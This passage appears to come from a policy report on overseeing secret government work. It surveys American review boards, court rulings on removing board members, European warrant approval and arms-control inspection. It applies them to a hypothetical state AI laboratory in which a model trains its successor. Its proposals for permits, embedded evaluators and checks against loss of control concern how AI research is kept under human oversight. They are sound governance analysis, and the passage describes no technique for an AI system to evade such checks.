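A cleared review board is separate from the agency it reviews, and its members hold security clearances and may see the agency's secrets. An inspector general, by contrast, works inside the agency under investigation, and the heads of several agencies can block an inquiry. Boards' powers vary a lot. An advisory board gives an opinion to an official who can ignore it. A reporting board takes its findings to Congress or the public, and the agency may have to answer them. An approval board has to consent before the work goes ahead.

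Presidents have had an advisory board on intelligence since 1956. Its members come from outside the government and can visit agencies and read classified files, according to AllGov's *President's Intelligence Advisory Board and Intelligence Oversight Board*, but they report to the president. John Kennedy used the board a great deal, while George H. W. Bush used it very little. The related Intelligence Oversight Board is supposed to tell the attorney general about apparent lawbreaking, but its lawyer's advice helped White House staff get around the Boland amendment. A president who wanted the hypothetical laboratory to continue could choose not to ask either board about it.

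### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The closest American example of a reporting board for intelligence is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Congress created it in 2004, after the 9/11 Commission wanted a check on the government's new powers. The board was initially part of the White House, where staff made more than 200 changes to its first report to Congress. One member, Lanny Davis, resigned over the edits in 2007, and later that year Congress re-established the board as a separate agency. The board has five seats, and no more than three members may belong to one party. The Senate confirms members for six-year terms.

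The board reviews the executive branch's counterterrorism actions and weighs the need for them against privacy and civil liberties. According to Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, board members can read classified documents and interview officials, and can go to an agency's head if someone refuses. They can also ask the attorney general to subpoena people outside the government. The board's mandate excludes covert operations.

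The board's best-known report concerned the NSA phone records program that Edward Snowden had exposed. In January 2014 three of the five members concluded that the law the government relied on, section 215 of the Patriot Act, didn't authorize the program. The board had seen the classified evidence and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to an investigation. Judges on the secret surveillance court had approved the program repeatedly since 2006, but none wrote an opinion explaining its legal basis until 2013. A federal appeals court also found the program unauthorized in May 2015, and Congress passed the law ending it a month later.

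The board has had less influence over Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target. This includes their communications with Americans. In 2014 the board unanimously found the core of the program lawful and valuable. In 2023 a 3–2 majority recommended requiring court approval to search the collected data for particular Americans. Congress renewed the law in April 2024 without that requirement, after an amendment to require a warrant failed in the House, 212 to 212.

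In both cases the board could tell lawmakers whether a secret program worked, which they could hardly have learned from critical news stories or sympathetic briefings. But it began studying the phone records program only after Snowden's leak. It had the right to read any relevant file but hadn't found the program earlier, just as the NSA's inspector general, who had the same right, hadn't found the warrantless surveillance.

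The privacy board was also small for its task. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, only one identified as a technologist, and that year's budget was $12.3 million. Just Security compares that budget with counterterrorism spending of about $175 billion in 2018. Only the chair among the board's members works full time, and by 2024 only one member had ever served a full six years. By then the board had published eight reports on counterterrorism programs and four follow-up assessments.

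### A proposal for a similar AI board

The 2024 Just Security article proposes that Congress either expand the privacy board or create a new body to oversee AI in national security systems. The White House budget office's AI rules exempt those systems, so the proposed oversight would cover everything the rules exempt, automatically including a classified training network.

Several details of the proposal would suit a research limit. The authority would review AI systems from planning and development through deployment, so it could start before a system was in use. It could see training data, testing processes and the models themselves. Each agency's head would have to name a senior official to notify the authority of any existing or proposed national security AI system. This would make the authority less reliant on leaks than the privacy board was, though it depends on the official knowing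 about every special access program.

Members would work full time, and some would need expertise in machine learning. The article also recommends higher pay for technical staff and a much larger budget. It notes that the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security had $214.9 million to oversee a single department.

The authority could recommend that an agency stop using a system if the need for it didn't meaningfully outweigh the risks to privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The hypothetical laboratory might pass that test easily, because a model that trains its successor on an isolated network, using data the agency already holds, may not affect anyone's privacy. The board's mandate would have to include loss of control and compliance with the research limit, or its lawyers might reasonably conclude that the laboratory was outside its jurisdiction. Even with that mandate,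 the board could only recommend that the agency stop using the system.

### The board for nuclear weapons plants

Congress gave a reporting board more influence when it dealt with safety at nuclear weapons plants. In 1974, Congress had split up the Atomic Energy Commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed civilian reactors, while the weapons plants went to what became the Energy Department. That department mostly regulated its own safety, so a plant making plutonium for bombs usually didn't need an outside regulator's permission to run. The weapons plants were treated differently partly because of secrecy and partly because an outside regulator could have delayed weapons production.

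By the 1980s many of the weapons plants were old and poorly maintained. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 drew attention to the Department of Energy's reactors, and a National Academy of Sciences review the next year called for independent oversight. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board rather than hand the plants to the civilian regulator. The board had five seats for nuclear safety experts and a technical staff with security clearances.

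The safety board's main power is to make a recommendation that the Energy Secretary has to answer. It can't fine the department or close a plant.

1. The board sends the Secretary a draft, and the Secretary has 30 days to comment.
2. The board publishes the final recommendation, apart from anything classified.
3. The Secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it, in whole or in part.
4. If the Secretary accepts, the department has another 90 days to write a plan for carrying it out. If the Secretary rejects it, the board can reaffirm it, and the Secretary must then make a final decision and explain it to Congress.

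The Secretary can extend some of these deadlines. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety, it also sends the recommendation to the president. Secretaries have accepted most recommendations at least in part, presumably because publicly refusing to fix a plutonium plant is hard to defend.

The board also keeps resident inspectors at the main weapons sites, including Los Alamos and the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and take apart warheads. They walk through the buildings, attend meetings, and write short weekly reports that the board puts on its website. They can report that a glovebox leaked, for example, without revealing what the workers were making. Their work is probably the best evidence that outsiders can watch dangerous secret work continuously and tell the public something useful about it.

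The Energy Department tried to restrict this access in May 2018. A new order, 140.1, let officials withhold documents about decisions they hadn't yet made, and narrowed the range of facilities and hazards the department thought the board should examine. Board members objected that the law gave them, not the department, the right to decide what they needed to see. In December 2019 Congress amended the law to guarantee "prompt and unfettered access", and the department revised its order in 2020. The law for an AI board should state from the start that the board decides which records it needs, including drafts and unfinished plans, because the plan for the next run is often the most important document in AI research.

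In 2017 the safety board's chairman, Sean Sullivan, proposed abolishing it. The board has also had trouble keeping its seats filled. In 2025 it fell below the three members it needs for a quorum because members left and nobody replaced them. The resident inspectors could continue their visits, but a president who dislikes a board's recommendations can weaken it by not nominating anyone.

### Dismissals at the privacy board

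The privacy board lost its quorum more abruptly. On January 21, 2025, a White House official emailed members Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, giving them two days to resign or be dismissed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. They refused, and the president dismissed them. He also dismissed the third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin, who did not join their lawsuit (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). That left one member (Hendrix, *Watching the Watchers*, 2025). The board needs three for a quorum, according to the privacy group EPIC (2025).

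The board's staff kept working, and in spring 2026 they published a report on Section 702, shortly before Congress had to vote on the law again. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, calls the report a strong case for renewal. The staff found that FBI searches for Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and that the bureau followed the newest search rules 98.5 percent of the time. These figures are useful, and the staff also asked whether agents had become too reluctant to make proper searches. But a staff report has no dissents, whereas in 2014 and 2023 the public could read the members' disagreements alongside their findings.

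LeBlanc and Felten's lawsuit has mostly been about whether the president needs a reason to dismiss board members. The 2007 law gives members six-year terms but doesn't explicitly require a reason for dismissal. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the board's independent structure implied this requirement, and ordered the two men reinstated. On July 1 the D.C. Circuit suspended his order while the government appealed, reasoning that the president can dismiss officials of this rank at will unless a law clearly provides otherwise.

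Eleven members of Congress told the appeals court that Congress had deliberately moved the board out of the White House's control, according to MLex's *President shouldn't be able to remove PCLOB members at will* (2025). But in October 2025 the court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court ruled on the dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

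### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The FTC enforces consumer protection and competition laws. The law that created it let the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two commissioners, including Rebecca Slaughter, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court sided with him, 6 to 3, in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

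Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so he must be able to remove officials who use some of that power on his behalf. The Court held that the FTC's powers to issue binding rules, investigate businesses, decide cases and sue on behalf of the United States are plainly executive. The majority overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, except its observation that an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power" need not follow the same rule.

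The Court didn't define the limits of executive power, though it noted that some offices Congress creates may have no such power. It also left open the question of specialized courts outside the ordinary judiciary. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it voted 5 to 4 to leave a Federal Reserve governor in her post, relying on the central bank's distinct history. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the *Slaughter* decision would expose many other bodies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

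This is very bad for an AI permit commission whose independence rests on fixed terms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court said an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". A commission that licensed automated research at companies would do that. If it also licensed government laboratories, the president's claim to the power to remove its members would be at least as strong, since one of his subordinates would be overruling another.

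A board that only reviews the executive has a much better argument. The privacy board can't make rules, punish anyone or decide a case, and it needs the attorney general's help even to get a subpoena. The Supreme Court cited a passage of *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) to show that some offices lack executive power. That passage describes investigating and informing, which is roughly what the privacy board does, as work Congress could give to its own committees.

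This argument has two difficulties. First, the privacy board is legally part of the executive branch, and it advises the president and agencies on new policies as well as reporting to Congress. A court could decide that an official who advises the president is his assistant, whom he must be able to choose. Second, lower courts seem inclined to read *Slaughter* broadly. *NTSB Defeats Ex-Member's Race Bias Suit Over Removal* (Hoff, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a judge relied on *Slaughter* to reject a lawsuit by a dismissed member of the National Transportation Safety Board. That board is best known for investigating crashes and recommending changes, though it also decides appeals from pilots who lose their licenses.

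The privacy board case returned to the D.C. Circuit that month, alongside a dispute over another small board, as Birle (2026) reports in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* that the members' lawyer emphasized two changes Congress made in 2007. Congress took the board out of the Executive Office of the President and deleted a clause saying that members served at the pleasure of the president. These changes seem like decent evidence of what Congress wanted, but an explicit protection in the statute would have been far safer. James (2026) argues for the members in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* and warns that the outcome could affect other agencies.

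Winning in court might not revive the board. Walton's order let Felten serve only until January 29, 2026, at the latest, so only LeBlanc could still return, for a term that ends in 2028. The president would still have to nominate enough people to make a quorum.

### Designs that could survive the ruling

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still control how a commission acts, such as by setting a quorum or requiring a supermajority, even if it can't control whom the president dismisses. If an AI permit commission had five seats, with at most three for the president's party, and every permit needed four votes, at least one member from outside that party would have to agree. If the president dismissed the two members from outside the party, the other three couldn't approve any permits.

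Requiring a commission's permit for research would change the president's incentives. When the privacy board loses its quorum, the agencies it oversees have more freedom. If a permit commission lost its quorum, laboratories would have to wait, because research without a permit would be illegal. The law would need to require four votes on a five-seat commission, rather than four-fifths of the remaining members.

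The National Labor Relations Board shows how long the wait could be. After President Trump dismissed board member Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025, the board had no quorum for nearly a year and couldn't issue final decisions, according to the National Law Review's *NLRB Has a Quorum* (2026). On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear her case, the National Law Review's *End of the Line* reports. Todd Phillips, who studies these bodies, told Federal News Network that dismissals had left some commissions unable to function (*Washington talks a lot about regulations*, 2026). Someone who mainly fears loss of control might accept a year without permits, but someone who thinks a rival is six months behind would consider it a disaster.

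A president unwilling to wait would probably use a waiver. The clause proposed earlier allows waivers of up to 180 days, which is how long the laboratory's four runs take, so one waiver could cover the entire project. A 45-day limit would be better, with no waivers allowed while a dismissal leaves the commission without a quorum.

Congress could also put the reviewers in its own branch, as it did with the Government Accountability Office. The president can't dismiss the office's head, who serves a 15-year term. The office has staff with security clearances and has examined many classified weapons programs, but it can't sue to obtain records on activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. A similar office for AI could inspect laboratories and publish findings. It couldn't grant or refuse permits, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress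 can't give executive power to an official whom Congress itself can remove.

The remaining option is a court like the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, after the Church Committee's findings, to approve wiretaps of suspected spies in secret. The chief justice picks its 11 members from federal district judges, who have life tenure, so *Slaughter* doesn't put their jobs at risk.

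| Design | Can the president dismiss its members? | Can it refuse a permit? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting board in the executive branch | Disputed | No |
| Permit commission with fixed terms | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Permit commission that needs four votes of five | Almost certainly, but dismissals can also stop permits | Yes |
| Office serving Congress | No | No |
| Special court | No | Yes |

The surveillance court is independent, but its record is less reassuring. From 1979 through 2012 the government made about 33,900 applications and the court rejected 11, or roughly one in 3,000. Walton, who led the court before he heard the privacy board's case, replied in 2013 that this figure does not reflect the changes judges require. In a three-month count, about 24 percent of applications had changed substantially. Even so, the court approved the phone records program for years, while the part-time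 privacy board, with its small staff, read the law more skeptically.

One likely reason is that the court usually heard only from the government. In 2015 Congress told it to appoint outside experts, called amici, in important cases. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, an amicus warned the court that screening foreign travelers could reveal Americans' identities, and new limits followed. The blogger thinks these limits may be excessive, but they suggest that hearing from an outside expert can change the result.

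The judges also depend on what applicants tell them. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, all of which the court had approved. And beginning in 2001, the White House ran a surveillance program without seeking the court's orders.

A special court for AI research would have all these problems. It could reduce them with a permanent technical adviser who argues against each application and with evidence from inspectors who don't work for the applicant. An office serving Congress could supply the inspectors. Having Congress's staff find the facts and judges decide on permits seems to have the best chance of surviving *Slaughter*. Meeting Barron and Lederman's concern about such courts would require limiting the judge to a narrow question, such as whether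 a project exceeds the compute threshold and has passed the tests the law requires.

### Prior approval in Britain and the Netherlands

Other democracies have extended prior approval further into intelligence work. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, a warrant for interception or hacking signed by a minister usually needs a Judicial Commissioner's approval before it takes effect. The commissioners are current or former senior judges who check whether the minister's decision was necessary and proportionate. In an emergency the agency can start at once, but a commissioner must review the warrant within three working days, and the activity must stop if the commissioner refuses approval. If a commissioner refuses an ordinary warrant, the minister can appeal only to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the group.

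The Dutch board, the TIB (its Dutch initials), began work in May 2018. It has three members, at least two of whom must be experienced judges. The other seat has gone to technical experts, including Ronald Prins, who co-founded a computer security company, and the software developer Bert Hubert. When a minister authorizes hacking or the bulk interception of cables, the intelligence services can't begin until the TIB finds the authorization lawful. Its decision is binding, and a minister whose authorization is rejected can only submit a new request.

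British commissioners have approved well over 99 percent of warrants, while the Dutch TIB rejected a few percent of requests in its early years. The TIB's rejection rate may have been higher because one member understood the technology, but the services were also learning what a new board would accept. A low rejection rate can mean that a board is timid or that agencies have stopped sending it bad requests. Still, both records show that intelligence services can operate when outsiders can refuse their requests.

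The Dutch services complained that they couldn't always describe a hacking operation in advance, because each step depended on what they found in the previous one. A temporary law that took effect in 2024 moved some of the TIB's advance checks on technical risks to another oversight body, which watches operations as they happen and can order an end to them. Hubert had resigned in protest in 2022 because he thought the plan would weaken oversight.

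AI research has the same difficulty, since nobody can list thousands of experiments before seeing the results of the first hundred. A permit could approve the total compute, the tools and the tests, and leave the individual experiments to a supervisor who can halt them. Hubert's objection would still apply to any version that dropped the advance permit, because once a project is under way, its staff and money become reasons to let it continue.

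### Evaluators who work inside the laboratory

AI companies may soon test this kind of continuous supervision themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. These outside experts work inside the company, so they can watch a model being developed instead of testing it only once it is finished. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

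A state AI laboratory could have evaluators with security clearances. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's resident inspectors already do a similar job at Los Alamos, where the warhead secrets are at least as sensitive as most AI research. The evaluators would need the logs that record who launched each run and a way to test the model, but no copy of the model would have to leave the building.

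Recruitment would be difficult. Few people can judge frontier AI research, and most of them work for companies that may want defense contracts. An evaluator who hopes to work for the laboratory's supplier isn't very independent. A top secret clearance can take many months, and the evaluator would also need admission to the laboratory's special access program. Congress would need a group of cleared evaluators, perhaps a dozen at first, before the first permit application arrives. It would also need to bar them from taking jobs at the laboratories or their suppliers for a few years after they serve.

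The executive branch can also remove someone it can't dismiss by revoking their clearance, a decision courts rarely question. A law could give control of evaluators' clearances to an agency other than the one they inspect, and require that the committees receive written reasons within seven days of any revocation. It could also require the laboratory to stop training until a replacement arrives. The companies' evaluators have a different weakness, since they depend on a voluntary promise that a company can withdraw at any time.

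### Each board at the hypothetical laboratory

Suppose Congress has passed the research limit. The laboratory's lawyers have again checked each 45-day run separately and concluded that no permit is needed, although the project as a whole far exceeds the threshold.

The president's advisory board would learn of this only if someone told it. Its members could visit the laboratory and send the president a memo, but the president could ignore it.

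Today's privacy board would have a mandate to review the laboratory's work only if that work counted as counterterrorism. If the mandate were expanded, the agency's designated official might notify the board of the project. But the board's report on phone records took about seven months, even though that program was front-page news, and the laboratory needs only six months to finish.

A board like the one for nuclear weapons plants would do better, because a resident inspector might notice by day 10 that a model was choosing the experiments. If the board then took ten days to draft a recommendation and everyone used the full time that the nuclear law allows, the Secretary's comments would arrive on day 50 and the formal answer on day 95. The plan to fix the problem would be due on day 185, five days after the last run ended. The board could warn the president sooner if it found an imminent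 or severe threat, but it might struggle to show that a model posed such a threat before it had done anything harmful.

An approval board could block a project before it starts, but this laboratory would never apply because its lawyers don't think it needs to. The board would need help from someone already inside the laboratory. The evaluator who sees the logs on day 10 could add up the compute and ask the special court to halt the runs. The judge would only have to decide whether a project of that size had a permit, not whether the research was dangerous.

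## Arms control treaties and secret state programs

A special court could stop an American laboratory but would have no power over a Chinese or Russian one. Governments that want to restrain each other's secret weapons work have mostly relied on treaties. Several members of the nuclear, biological and chemical treaties broke them with secret programs. Inspectors caught some of these programs, but the first good evidence often came from a defector or an intelligence agency.

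### The nuclear states' exemption

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and has about 190 members. Five of them, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, may keep nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967. The others promise never to acquire any, and they must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, check their nuclear material. The five promise to negotiate toward disarmament, but the treaty doesn't oblige them to admit inspectors, so an American weapons laboratory such as Los Alamos could design a new warhead without telling the IAEA.

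The United States voluntarily accepts some IAEA inspections. President Johnson offered to allow them in 1967, partly because countries such as West Germany complained that inspections would burden only their industries. Under an agreement that took effect in 1980, American officials list eligible civilian facilities, leaving out any with "direct national security significance", and the IAEA picks a few to inspect. In 2009 the United States also accepted the tougher inspection rules that the IAEA had written after discovering Iraq's program, but with a similar exclusion. American officials decide what the exclusion covers, and the IAEA can't overrule them.

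The exclusion serves the five nuclear states' own interests, but it also helps prevent proliferation. The treaty forbids these states to help anyone else build a nuclear weapon, and many IAEA inspectors come from countries without nuclear weapons. An inspector who learned how a warhead works could take the design home.

Countries without nuclear weapons also have a military exemption, though a smaller one. They may withdraw material from normal inspection to fuel a submarine reactor, as long as they don't use it in an explosive. No country has used this exemption yet, but Australia and Brazil plan to have nuclear-powered submarines.

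### Iraq's hidden program

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared. They had no practical way to search the other buildings, where Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb. Western analysts weren't looking for calutrons, the large electromagnetic machines used in one of Iraq's methods for enriching uranium. The United States had built calutrons during the Second World War and later abandoned them as inefficient.

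The program came to light only because Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to disclose its weapons programs and admit inspectors, but Iraq's first declaration left out the bomb project. An Iraqi engineer then defected and told American officials about the calutrons. In June inspectors chased a convoy near Fallujah and photographed the machines on the trucks while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. In September another team found bomb design documents in Baghdad, and Iraqi guards held the inspectors in a parking lot for four days, trying to get the papers back.

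Even then, the inspectors didn't know everything. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programs, defected in August 1995. Iraq then handed over a large cache of documents and admitted that in 1990 it had started a crash project to make a bomb from the reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, which the IAEA had been checking. The inspectors visited about every six months, and Iraqi scientists hoped to extract the uranium between visits, before anyone noticed.

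In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, which countries can choose to add to their existing inspection agreements. Inspectors had mainly checked whether a country's declaration was correct, and the protocol lets them also check whether it is complete. A country that accepts it must report on its uranium mines, its manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many more places on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces for dust, because a few particles may show that someone enriched uranium there.

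Sampling works well once inspectors are at the right site. In 1992 the IAEA's analysis of North Korean plutonium showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. After an Iranian exile group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, samples from the plant contained highly enriched uranium that Iran hadn't declared. But a government can still block the next visit. When the IAEA demanded access to two suspected North Korean waste sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb.

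Inspectors can also be right without changing a government's decision. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and in March 2003 the IAEA's director told the Security Council that his staff had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The United States invaded that month anyway, and its own search later confirmed the IAEA's finding.

### How New START counted warheads

The United States and Russia went much further than the Non-Proliferation Treaty required. Their New START treaty took effect in February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Under the treaty, officers from each country entered some of the other's most secret military bases to count weapons.

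Under New START, the United States and Russia told each other twice a year how many warheads they had deployed, with separate figures for each missile and submarine base. They also notified each other when a missile moved or changed status, and every missile had its own identification number. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left its factory at Votkinsk so that American satellites could follow it, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

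Each side could then make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, a warhead count went like this:

1. The hosts declared how many reentry vehicles were on each deployed missile at the base. A reentry vehicle is the shell that protects one warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere.
2. The inspectors chose one missile.
3. The hosts opened it, after covering the reentry vehicles if they wished.
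4. The inspectors counted the covered shapes and compared the number with the declaration.

New START inspectors never saw a warhead because they only needed to know how many there were. By April 2020, the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notices, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* (2020). They averaged about 36 inspections a year, the most the treaty allowed the two countries combined.

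Ten missiles a year may sound like too few. Suppose a country has 400 deployed missiles and secretly puts extra warheads on 40 of them. If inspectors choose at random, the chance that they open at least one of the 40 in a year is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

Over five years, the chance of detection rises above 99 percent. If the country cheats on only four missiles, the chance is about 10 percent in one year and 40 percent over five. So the inspections were good at catching large violations but poor at catching small ones, which is acceptable when a few extra warheads would hardly change the nuclear balance.

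New START didn't count warheads in storage or open weapons laboratories to inspection, and it allowed both sides to develop new missiles. Between 2011 and 2020, the United States and Russia together cut 638 deployed warheads, which the Federation of American Scientists estimated was less than 8 percent of their remaining stockpiles.

### The end of New START

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia refused to readmit American inspectors in 2022, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data and notices, and the United States then withheld its own.

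The loss of inspections made American estimates less precise. In January 2025, the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* expressed high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024. But Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for part of the year, and the department couldn't certify that Russia had complied. It was relying on satellites and other intelligence methods instead of inspectors, and these can find a silo more easily than they can count the warheads inside a missile.

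New START had already lost most of its checks when it expired on February 5, 2026. Its expiry left American and Russian strategic weapons without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026). It also ended a rule against interfering with the satellites that each side used to watch the other, a loss that worried some of the experts surveyed in the Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits*. The State Department's yearly reports on the treaty stopped as well. Members of Congress had used them to question officials in private briefings, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn't*.

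Russia said on February 11 that it would keep to the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). On November 19 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no concrete agreement, Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. China still wants the United States and Russia to make deep cuts before it accepts any limit.

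The Federation of American Scientists considers on-site inspections politically implausible for now and points to a proposal called "Cooperative Technical Means", in which countries would monitor each other's launchers and bombers with national or commercial satellites. This monitoring could preserve part of what New START provided, but it probably couldn't replace the warhead counts.

### Checking a warhead without seeing it

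A treaty that required countries to dismantle warheads would need a harder kind of inspection, because inspectors would have to confirm that the object presented to them was a real warhead. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative, which was meant to cover plutonium that the two countries no longer needed for weapons. According to *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001), most of the technical work concerned material with secret characteristics, including intact parts of dismantled warheads. The IAEA had to reach "credible and independent conclusions" without learning anything about how to design or make a weapon.

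Inspectors can check a warhead component by measuring its attributes, which are features it should have. An inspector might ask whether a sealed container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and whether its mass exceeds an agreed minimum. Detectors can measure all three by recording the radiation that escapes from the container. But the full recording could also reveal the plutonium's exact mass and composition, which are secret.

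An information barrier puts the detectors and a computer behind a shield. The computer compares the secret measurements with the agreed thresholds, and the inspector sees only "pass" or "fail" for each attribute, as *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes. The host wants to be sure that the machine leaks nothing else, while the inspector wants to be sure that the host hasn't rigged it to pass everything. One remedy is to build several identical machines and let the inspector choose one to use and another to take apart. Both sides can also test the machine on unclassified plutonium.

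An ordinary lump of weapons-grade plutonium might pass an attribute test. The template method is harder to cheat. The inspector checks only whether each object matches a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. This fails if the host supplies a fake as the template. Inspectors could reduce that risk by taking the template from a deployed missile they picked themselves, since a country is unlikely to keep fakes on its missiles.

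Researchers have since tried to hide the secrets with physics, so that nobody has to trust a computer. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a method that puts the same mask, of unknown composition, in front of both the template and the object. In a simplified example, the detector reads 50 both times. The inspector learns that the two match, but can't work out what is in the warhead without knowing how much of the 50 came from the mask. Laboratories have demonstrated an earlier version, and a team at the China Institute of Atomic Energy has built on the idea.

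No treaty has used these methods. The three parties dropped the initiative in 2002 as relations changed. Scientists demonstrated a working attribute machine in 2009, so the obstacle seems to have been more political than technical.

### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members may not develop, produce or keep biological agents "of types and in quantities" that peaceful or protective purposes don't justify. The ban formally covers secret military laboratories in every member state and gives the great powers no special status. But the convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

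The Soviet Union helped sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention and expanded its own weapons program almost immediately afterward. In the early 1970s the government created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business. According to Ken Alibek, who became its first deputy director, Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people at its peak, and the whole Soviet program about twice as many. Its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and tried to make antibiotic-resistant bacteria. The factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could reportedly have made hundreds of tons of anthrax in a year of war. Historians doubt some of Alibek's claims but accept that the program was enormous.

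The Soviet biological weapons program ran for about 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, even though an accident nearly exposed it early on. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found this plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team that found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day of the leak. The team published its results in 1994, 15 years after the deaths.

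Western governments learned how big the Soviet biological weapons program was from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Britain and the United States complained privately to Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. The hosts stalled and denied everything, but at a Siberian institute a laboratory worker told the British inspector David Kelly that staff there were studying smallpox. The institute was not one of the two laboratories permitted to keep the virus.

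Alibek had believed the Americans were running a secret program of their own. In December 1991 he joined a Soviet delegation to American sites, including a former weapons plant, and found no sign of one. He moved to the United States the next year and told the CIA what he knew. Earlier visits might have made the Soviet program harder to justify to its own staff, though the generals who ran it may not have cared.

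President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had violated the convention and ordered it to stop. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that September to visit each other's sites. The visits ended within a few years in a dispute over access. Foreign inspectors have never entered Russia's main military biological laboratories, so nobody outside Russia can say with confidence that the work there ended.

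### The American projects of 2001

On September 4, 2001, *The New York Times* reported three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet to learn how well it spread its contents. To see whether a terrorist could build a germ factory unnoticed, the Pentagon had assembled a small one in Nevada from commercial equipment and used it to make harmless bacteria. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to check whether the American vaccine worked against it.

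Officials called all three defensive, and the convention does allow work on agents for protection. The bomblet was the hardest to justify because the convention separately bans weapons "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes". Critics, including former officials, pointed out that this clause makes no exception for research. The government answered that a copy built to study a threat wasn't designed for a hostile purpose. Government lawyers had disagreed about this before the story appeared.

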